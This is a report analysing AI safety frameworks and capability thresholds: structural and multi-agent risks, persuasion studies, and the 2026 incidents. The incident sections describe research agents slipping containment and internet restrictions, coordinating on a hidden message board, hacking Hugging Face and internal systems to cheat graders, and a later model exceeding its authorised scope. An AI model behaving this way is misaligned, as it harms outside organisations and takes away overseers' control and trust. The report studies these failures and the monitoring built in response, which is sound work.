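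4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
5. People can no longer influence the outcomes that matter to them, and in the worst case can't afford land, energy or other necessities.

None of these steps requires a sudden leap in ability, and every AI system involved could be doing what its owner asked. In the milder version, people grow richer while they lose control. With no deaths or lost property, the harm would fall below the thresholds in the American laws even if those laws didn't require it to come from a single incident.

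OpenAI's framework can cover slow harms if they have no feasible remedy, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. But the milder version would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and no test of a single model would track either version.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He objects that the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers may organise, voters may turn against AI and governments may restrict it, depending on how people interpret the technology as well as on what it does.

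Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. If citizens demand and receive a share of the wealth that AI creates from the government, they depend on the state for their income, while the state depends less on them for taxes. The policy could protect their standard of living and still weaken their political position.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios contain too little conflict to serve as forecasts. But resistance might not make the transition safe. He suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social upheaval before the technology arrives. Testing a model would detect this upheaval no better than it would detect a gradual loss of influence.

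Labour law already deals with some of the harm by governing dismissals, wages and working conditions. But it mainly protects people who have jobs, and it adds to the cost of employing them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems carry few equivalent costs, so stronger protection for workers could give companies another reason to replace them. They suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors. But countries that give up some of the economic benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't.

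### Pressure from rivals

Competition drives much of this displacement. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts overlook such pressures because they sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused a system or the system that malfunctioned. A structural risk comes from the situation people are in and would stay about the same if any one of them behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

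One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. AI could improve data collection and analysis enough for one country to track another's submarines and missiles. The other country might then fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might not involve any AI systems.

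California's law probably wouldn't cover a nuclear war that started because one country used a model to search for another's submarines. The war would far exceed the law's threshold for deaths and might well count as a single incident, but the model would only have analysed data, which isn't one of the routes to harm that the law lists. A developer could test how well a model locates submarines, but the danger also depends on what the other country believes, since its generals might strike first if they overestimate the model.

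Competition can also make a capable system dangerous. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal crash. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A test of the car's vision would have correctly given a reassuring result, even though the car was dangerous.

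The Uber crash was both an accident and a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* discusses this kind of overlap and warns that a category based on how much structural causes matter would have vague boundaries. A threshold for structural risk in general would therefore be very hard to write, but existing thresholds cover some cases. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI will increase the pressure on countries to hack each other's networks pre-emptively. Testing against a cyber threshold would at least show a developer whether its model has the ability involved.

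Within one country, the usual remedy is regulation and legal liability, which apply to every competitor. Competition law already addresses another of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, the monopolies that may form if AI favours large companies. They think the biggest domestic obstacle is that regulators lack resources and expertise. No authority can impose a rule on every country, so domestic law offers little help with the nuclear case.

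### Failures among many systems

AI systems can also put pressure on one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group of AI agents can fail: agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

Suppose thousands of companies let AI agents trade on their behalf. One agent misreads a price and sells. Other agents take the sale as a sign of bad news and sell too, which pushes the price down and makes the first agent's mistake look correct. Each agent could have passed a test of trading alone, because the feedback loop exists only when they trade with each other.

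Developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors acceptable in one system can compound across a network, and that a group of agents may develop dangerous abilities or goals that nobody could attribute to any one of them. For example, a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack might still complete several harmless-looking parts of one for another agent that combines them.

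California's law might not cover a market crash caused by many AI agents, even if the crash were a single incident with losses far above $1 billion. The law requires a model to have "materially contributed" to the harm, which would be hard to show if each agent had made only a tiny share of the trades. Crashing a market by mistake also isn't among the routes to harm that the law lists.

Other laws cover some of these failures. Financial regulators already deal with automated trading, and Hammond and colleagues recommend learning from that experience. Competition law is less suited to collusion among agents, because regulators usually have to show some kind of agreement between companies, and agents may each learn to keep prices high without making one.

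### Power in a few hands

When power becomes concentrated, it may be obvious who is responsible, but that person or government may be acting lawfully. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen in a state. Even a dictator needs police officers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and this limits how badly the dictator can treat the communities they come from. A government that automated these jobs would need much less cooperation from people. It could also use AI surveillance to predict protests and stop them before they grew. Each step might be legal, and the government could justify it by pointing to lower crime and better public services.

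The leaders of an AI company could also use its models to gain political influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the companies behind the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models will argue for. If both sides in an election relied on the same company's model, the company could influence the result even though both sides had equal access.

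The existing thresholds aren't designed to address the concentration of power. OpenAI's biology threat model concerns people outside any government, and California's law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The safeguards that a threshold triggers mostly protect against outsiders stealing or misusing a model, so they do less to stop an insider who has permission to use it. One safeguard, restricting a dangerous model to trusted people, could even concentrate power further.

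Testing alone wouldn't resolve the problem, because the danger depends on who controls the model and whether anyone can stop them. An evaluator could show that a model can run a surveillance system, but a well-supervised police force might use the same ability to find missing children.

The European code includes concentration of power among the examples that companies must consider. Constitutional, election and competition laws also limit what officials, campaigns and dominant companies may do. These protections work as long as courts and regulators are independent enough to enforce them, and a government that needed fewer people's cooperation could ignore these laws more easily.

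### Manipulation, the borderline case

Persuasion could help someone gain this kind of power, and researchers can measure it fairly directly in a single model, which they can't do for most of the other abilities involved. Developers and regulators disagree about whether it belongs among the thresholds, and OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its framework.

Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from AISI, the University of Oxford and two other universities, ran four persuasion experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked to either a person or an AI model without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

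The AI models faced strong opponents. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

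| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | Further shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After about eight hours of practice, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers limited its writing to roughly human length and speed.

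Much of the unrestricted models' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted models. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

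These results would be precise enough for a threshold. The 95% interval for AI's lead over debaters in the same setting runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points, which excludes zero, whereas the trial of novices in a laboratory couldn't show whether AI helped. If a company set a threshold at persuading people better than professional canvassers do, the models in this study would, on average, have crossed it.

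But the size of a shift in one conversation doesn't measure damage to a country's politics, partly because most of the shift fades. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also couldn't detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or make them add up.

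The number of people a persuader reaches can also matter more than its skill. If a campaign gets 1% of voters to have one such conversation, and the lasting effect is 1.9 points, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.019 points. A persuader half as effective that reached half of all voters would move it by 0.475 points, or 25 times as much. The experiments measured the effect on paid participants, but a campaign would first have to find voters willing to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. An AI company might not face that obstacle, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics.

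The political effect also depends on what else people hear. If rival parties use equally persuasive models, their efforts may largely cancel out. If AI replaces campaign material that was even more misleading, voters may end up better informed. The attitude scale doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. A model that changes someone's mind with good evidence also gets the same score as one that manipulates them with invented statistics.

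In Kasirzadeh's scenario, fakes become so common that people can't tell which documents are genuine. This political damage might not appear as persuasion, because someone who has stopped believing any source may not have moved towards either side of a policy question. But that person will be harder to convince of anything true, including official advice in an emergency.

Persuasion is therefore measurable, but the experiment doesn't "closely track" severe harm, which OpenAI's criterion requires. Election law covers some of the remaining danger, for example by limiting campaign spending or foreign interference. Those rules help much less when a popular chatbot gives slightly slanted answers to ordinary questions between elections.

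### What a better test would change

The table shows which conditions exclude each pathway. "Partly" means that a condition excludes some versions of the pathway but not others.

| Pathway | No test of a single model | No single incident | No net-new ability | No attributable actor | Harm only after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative collapse | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
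| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Structural pressure | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Failures among many systems | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Manipulation | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

The net-new condition excludes the fewest pathways. Propaganda, surveillance and reckless competition are old, but AI can make their results new in scale or cost. No earlier ruler could have replaced most soldiers and officials with software. Some other pathways depend on timing. For instance, an insider could misuse a model before its release, and a rival country might react to a system that nobody had yet used.

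Better tests would help most with failures that arise when many AI systems interact. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing groups of agents for dangerous abilities, running open-ended simulations, and studying how well the results match real deployments. A developer could do much of this before release with many copies of its own model, but it would still miss some failures because it couldn't easily reproduce the mix of agents that other companies will deploy.

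Researchers could also improve tests of manipulation by running repeated conversations over several months to see whether the effects build up, or by exposing the same people to rival persuaders to see whether the effects cancel out. These tests would come closer to measuring political harm, but developers would still need usage data to learn how many people a model reaches.

For the slower routes, researchers would have to measure society as well as models. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. They would also track how complex new laws are, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. She acknowledges that identifying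 early warning signs is an open problem.

Developers can study some loss of influence among their own users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in real use of language models, which can occur when relying on AI distorts someone's view of reality or leaves them with value judgments that aren't authentically their own. It distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Measuring situational disempowerment wouldn't necessarily reveal the structural kind. Millions of people could each sensibly let AI handle some task, with no distortion in any conversation, and together still lose influence over the economy.

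Even an accurate measure of AI's role in society wouldn't work as a capability threshold. Suppose statisticians found that AI made half of all investment decisions at large companies, and governments agreed that this was too much. No single model would have exceeded that limit, and withdrawing one would change little because companies could switch to another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that much of the work of addressing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs.

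No better test would remove the single-incident rule or California's exclusion of lawful federal activity. Only a change in the law could do that.

Better records of what each agent did could help assign responsibility, but more in some cases than others. They could help investigators work out which agents contributed most to a market crash. They would help much less with the nuclear example, where both governments might have acted defensively and every AI system might have worked as intended.

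## Did thresholds cover the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody had told them to. Most developers' frameworks already included hacking as a risk, so these incidents show how thresholds work on a known risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began during cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI was running on several models in July 2026. One was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test questions.

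METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools.

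OpenAI had a threshold for the ability involved, cybersecurity. It rated Sol "High" in that area, and some Sol agents took part, but the research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI's account gives no rating for it. Its agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which is part of the "Critical" definition, but one campaign doesn't show that a model can do this against many hardened critical systems. The agents also pooled their work, which OpenAI says made them far more capable than any one agent might be alone. Testing a single agent could therefore have understated the danger.

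The threshold had little effect at the stage when the incident happened. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before a model rated "High" is released, but not while it is being developed, so the rating wouldn't have obliged the company to monitor a research model during a test.

A "Critical" rating would have required more, but a developer has to test a model before rating it. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do, and the agents broke out during the tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the research model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A threshold offers little protection against a model that the developer has wrongly placed below it or hasn't yet rated.

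Ability explains how the agents could break in, but not why they did. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Most already had the right answer but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so their continued attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. OpenAI also found that a training run behind the research model had rewarded similar cheating, which may have strengthened the tendency to cheat.

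The company later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions, though its underlying ability presumably changed much less. Even in July, some agents read the message board and declined to join in.

OpenAI had no threshold for this behaviour. The two areas closest to what the agents did, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, were only Research Categories, so OpenAI had not stated a level of misbehaviour at which it would stop a test.

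Containment also failed. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the company restarted the tests after repairing the affected service. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

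### Anthropic's tests and the Australian portal

Anthropic and Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

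The misconfiguration suggests that containment was the main failure. If testers tell a model to attack a target and accidentally connect it to a real company, the model can cause harm while following its instructions. Whether the model should have noticed the mistake and stopped is a question of propensity. A hacking threshold could cover the model's ability to carry out the attack, but it would have prevented the breaches only if crossing it had required Anthropic to check which systems its test environments could reach.

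The Australian case is harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed in September that one of its agents had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal in June. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this as hacking a government website. If the agent had to get past serious defences, OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover the ability. If the files were easy to reach, a model far below "High" could have opened them, and the failure was in the agent's propensity to do so and the access OpenAI had given it. Either way, the release rule at "High" wouldn't have restricted an agent still in training or testing.

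Tests of ability can also miss problems that appear only when people use a model for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work for long periods. This use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

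### The case for the cyber thresholds

On a more favourable reading, the thresholds covered the right danger and the safeguards failed. The agents caused harm through hacking, and OpenAI already tracked that risk and had built protections for models that were good at it. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. It also says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also emphasises missed warnings and gaps in monitoring.

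Both of OpenAI's claims are plausible, but they come from the company whose safeguards are in question. The claim about the early alert is also about a system that OpenAI revised after the attack, so it doesn't show that the July version would have worked as well.

Hacking ability was the right thing to track, as the favourable reading holds. But the safeguards were absent partly because the rule attached to the "High" threshold focused on release. If OpenAI had also required its production protections when testing every "High" model, it might have prevented the attack without adding a category or a better test. Such a rule would make some evaluations harder, because a model that refuses or stops early reveals less of its ability. OpenAI could still have run the monitors, because monitoring a model need not make it refuse.

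### Two Astra models, two kinds of decision

The capability threshold worked more as intended for GPT-6 Astra. After the August pause over the model's hacking ability, OpenAI gathered more evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and released it with restrictions. OpenAI planned to limit access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

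Some of the evidence for release concerned misuse. OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, and Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on classifiers and access restrictions.

OpenAI separately tested Astra's propensity to attack other targets instead of doing its task. It took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra behaved better in this test even though it was the stronger hacker, and a capability threshold doesn't measure that difference in behaviour. The result would be less reassuring if Astra had recognised that it was being tested.

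GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model, did worse on this kind of evidence. It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and OpenAI shelved its planned October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The reported reason was the model's behaviour, not a new capability rating. A higher rating in hacking wasn't possible, because "Critical" is the top level.

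The threshold may still have influenced the second decision. For models with Astra's level of hacking ability, OpenAI says its safeguards must address unauthorised actions by the model as well as attacks by its users. Poor alignment results could therefore mean a model at this level lacks the safeguards it needs for release. But the framework doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its authority before OpenAI must hold it back. Outsiders can roughly compare the evidence on Astra with a written definition of "Critical", but they have no equivalent standard for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

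### What OpenAI had changed by November

OpenAI extended its protections to stages that the "High" threshold had largely left alone.

| Stage | Before the July attack | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Monitoring of many frontier training runs; no internet for some tasks | No live internet for frontier training; monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools for models at Sol's level or above |
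| Testing | Reduced safeguards and no monitoring in the cyber tests behind the incident | Monitoring of all tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above |
| Internal use | Monitoring of most use of coding agents | A safety review first, then monitoring of all use with tools |
| External release | A decision based on capability ratings and safeguards | A further safety review, with monitoring in most settings |

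The monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitors add about 20% to the computing cost of the work they watch. After one of the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

Containment failed again in a second incident in September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI says its improved monitoring detected the breach, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

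In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026) adds in *Stopped in 35 secs* that all requests to the models are blocked if the service becomes unavailable. Raj also writes that every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case. These safety cases may be much less rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power. In September, OpenAI had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching those industries would be hard.

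OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider internal use, according to its *AI policy window*. It then announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Sam Altman's promise to treat them like employees.

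OpenAI's preparedness team assessed the older thresholds. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The new measures supplement the thresholds. OpenAI says its approach "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and its treatment of Astra is an example. The general rule already required monitoring when Astra used tools in training or testing. Once OpenAI suspected the model had "Critical" hacking ability, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's other tool use. The company's more recent proposal for common industry limits also keeps thresholds (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

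But the monitoring rule depends on general ability, so it would probably have covered July's research model even if OpenAI had still underestimated how well the model could hack.

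## Should a risk have to be measurable before it is governed?

OpenAI now monitors its most capable models even if no test has found a specific danger in them, but it still sets a threshold for a danger only if tests can closely track it. Whether requiring such tests is sensible depends partly on what the rule would make a company do, since stopping a release needs a stronger justification than keeping records.

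### The case for the requirement

A company that promises to act "if a model becomes dangerous" can later decide that its new model isn't dangerous. A promise tied to a test result is harder to reinterpret under commercial pressure. It also gives the company time to prepare protections against weapons and hacking, which the Frontier Model Forum notes can need significant resources and lead time.

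*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online forum post, suggests what happens when nobody writes a trigger down. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause AI development if a model seemed deceptive or misaligned, and argues that models have since met such conditions or nearly met them. The argument relies on hindsight, because the writer chose the triggers after seeing what models did. A real commitment made in 2020 would have avoided this problem by setting the triggers in advance.

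Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people can agree on a commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous model will exist. Those who expect one soon will expect the safeguards to start soon, while those who think it will never exist will expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

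Outsiders can check a commitment only if its wording implies some test. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers could then use tests that are easier to run and cover skills the hard task requires, since a model that fails those would probably fail the hard task too. If a model passed the limit eval, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous capability, and the developer should act as though the model probably had it.

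This requirement is looser than OpenAI's, because a threshold only has to guide the design of a test. Persuasion meets it, so a company could require measurability and still include persuasion. One of Karnofsky's six proposed thresholds is a dramatic increase in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured, for example, by how many people change their vote per dollar spent.

Measurable thresholds can also limit arbitrary power. The Frontier Model Forum warns that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without them. The same concern applies to governments, because an official who can block a model for seeming dangerous can also favour one company over another. A published threshold gives a company whose model is blocked grounds for an appeal.

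The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust their judgement. When railways, utilities and rival agencies challenged the US Army Corps of Engineers' dams and waterways, the Corps responded with increasingly uniform rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers had a more secure position and could rely more on their own discretion. AI companies and their regulators are closer to the American case. Porter's account suggests that they would want even poor numerical tests, because a number helps them defend a decision even if it doesn't improve it.

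The last advantage is that a clear target directs effort to problems that people can solve. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), Karnofsky credits Anthropic's biology threshold with making its models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and he believes the company wouldn't have achieved as much without something like the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

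Anthropic's higher thresholds, by contrast, removed the urgency. Staff generally took them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought the company couldn't achieve in time without drastically slowing development. A target has to be achievable to focus effort, and being able to measure a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a safeguard against it.

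### What kind of measurement?

Some defenders of measurability want a probability of harm, while OpenAI's criterion requires only a test of ability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can calculate a probability, either from the structure of a game such as dice or from records of many similar events, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group in this way. Most important business decisions are uncertain in this sense, and people still make them, by judgement. Knight thought profit came from bearing uncertainty that nobody could insure against.

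In Knight's terms, an AI-assisted pandemic is an uncertainty. Testing how much a model helps a novice doesn't change this, because the result doesn't show how many people will attempt an attack or how often they will succeed. Setting a capability threshold is a way to govern an uncertainty by measuring one of its possible causes. OpenAI can't justify its criterion by arguing that only calculable risks deserve rules, because none of the dangers it tracks is calculable.

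Andy Stirling, a scholar of science and technology policy, added a second distinction, which he summarised in *Keep It Complex* (2010). He asked how well people understand the possible outcomes, in addition to how well they can estimate the probabilities.

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well founded** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities poorly founded** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

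Stirling argued that conventional risk assessment suits only cases where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both well understood. For uncertainty, he recommended methods such as scenarios and tests of how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions. He recommended deliberation among people who define the harm differently for ambiguity, and monitoring, flexibility and reversible decisions for ignorance. He objected that institutions often treat uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance as risk because a single figure is easier to use and defend.

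Requiring risks to be measurable works best for dangers that fall under uncertainty, such as a biological attack, because people broadly agree on what the harm would be. It works badly for manipulation, which is more ambiguous. People disagree about when a shift in someone's opinion is harmful, and a more precise persuasion experiment won't settle that. It also works badly for dangers that nobody has thought of, which fall under ignorance, because there is nothing yet to test.

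### Does coverage follow technique or danger?

Critics of the requirement can put their argument in four steps:

1. Safety rules cover the dangers that people can measure.
2. What people can measure depends on current testing techniques.
3. How easily people can measure a danger has little to do with how serious it is.
4. Therefore, what the rules cover depends on testing techniques and not on how serious the dangers are.

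Measurability only partly explains which risks the rules cover. It partly fits OpenAI's decision on nuclear weapons, but not the decisions on persuasion, which OpenAI dropped without citing measurability and Google DeepMind added before its tests were mature. OpenAI's earlier framework had set a "Critical" threshold for persuasion, quoted by thezvi, at content that could make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests.

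Anthropic's third policy is another counterexample. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how its successors are trained or used. This risk is hard to test for. The policy also removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, it removed them based on an estimate of the danger.

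What people can measure depends on technique, but rules also influence which techniques people develop. Karnofsky expects a commitment to give test designers a clear goal, so a threshold can be set before a good test exists. But if developers build tests mainly for dangers they already track, the same process could widen the gap in measurement between those dangers and others. In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing, Michael Power found that organisations reshape their work so that auditors can check it. Auditors then often examine the organisation's control systems rather than the work itself. An AI company could similarly become very good at documenting its tests without learning much more about the danger.

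*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a company's safety levels as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers it from test results and other evidence. The instrument is reliable if different assessors reach the same result, and valid if the result reflects the actual risk. Requiring risks to be measurable can favour reliability over validity, because outsiders can check reliability more easily. For example, ten laboratories could give a model the same virology quiz, get the same score, and all be wrong about whether the model helps people make weapons.

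The third step, that measurability and seriousness are largely unrelated, is the hardest to assess. There is some reason to expect a link, because a specific causal path makes a danger easier to test for and is also evidence that the danger is real. But some dangers are serious because they are hard to detect, such as a model that conceals its intentions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but such models still show subtler biases in how they describe different groups. Fixing the problems that are easy to measure can leave the others in place and make the model look better than it is.

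The argument refutes any claim that a framework's list reflects the most serious dangers. It doesn't show that technique alone determines the list, because companies also respond to severity, cost and law.

### Ignored, postponed or covered elsewhere

A company that sets no threshold for a danger may have ignored it, postponed a decision about it, or left it to another rule. Critics sometimes write as though there is no protection in any of these cases. One can tell the cases apart by asking who has to act on the danger, and by when.

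OpenAI postponed a decision on its Research Categories. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* describes them as areas that don't "yet" meet its criteria, but the company set no deadline for deciding. It eventually wrote tiers for loss of control in the document on its legal duties, so the European code's requirements probably prompted them more than any advance in testing did.

Anthropic also postponed a decision on persuasion, saying in its March 2025 policy that it was consulting experts but that the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Williams and Freund mention no category for it in their account of the next major version, from 2026. A postponement with no date or condition for ending it can last indefinitely, and outsiders then can't distinguish it from neglect.

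The claim that other rules cover a danger is easier to check. OpenAI's ban on political manipulation applies to persuasion now, and the European code requires the company to assess manipulation. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that if-then commitments may not suit risks that build up over many small incidents, and thought people might best handle these by noticing harmful trends and reacting. This division is reasonable if someone is responsible for watching the trends and has the power to respond. For the gradual loss of human influence, existing labour, competition and election laws provide only part of that responsibility and power.

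Frameworks give the least attention to dangers that nobody has identified. They can't set a threshold for an unknown danger, but they could require a company to search for new dangers, keep a margin of safety or estimate how many its list of known dangers might miss. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks make almost no commitment even to search.

### An incomplete list and a confident claim

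*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, concentrates on these unidentified dangers. It reviews five company frameworks, including the first version of OpenAI's, from 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published the critique, but the three write for themselves and not for the institute.

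They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A careful group would avoid the mines it can detect, improve its detector, and find some way to avoid the mines it still can't detect. They find that most frameworks attempt to avoid the risks that can be detected, some do a little to improve detection, and almost none provide a way to avoid the risks that still can't be detected.

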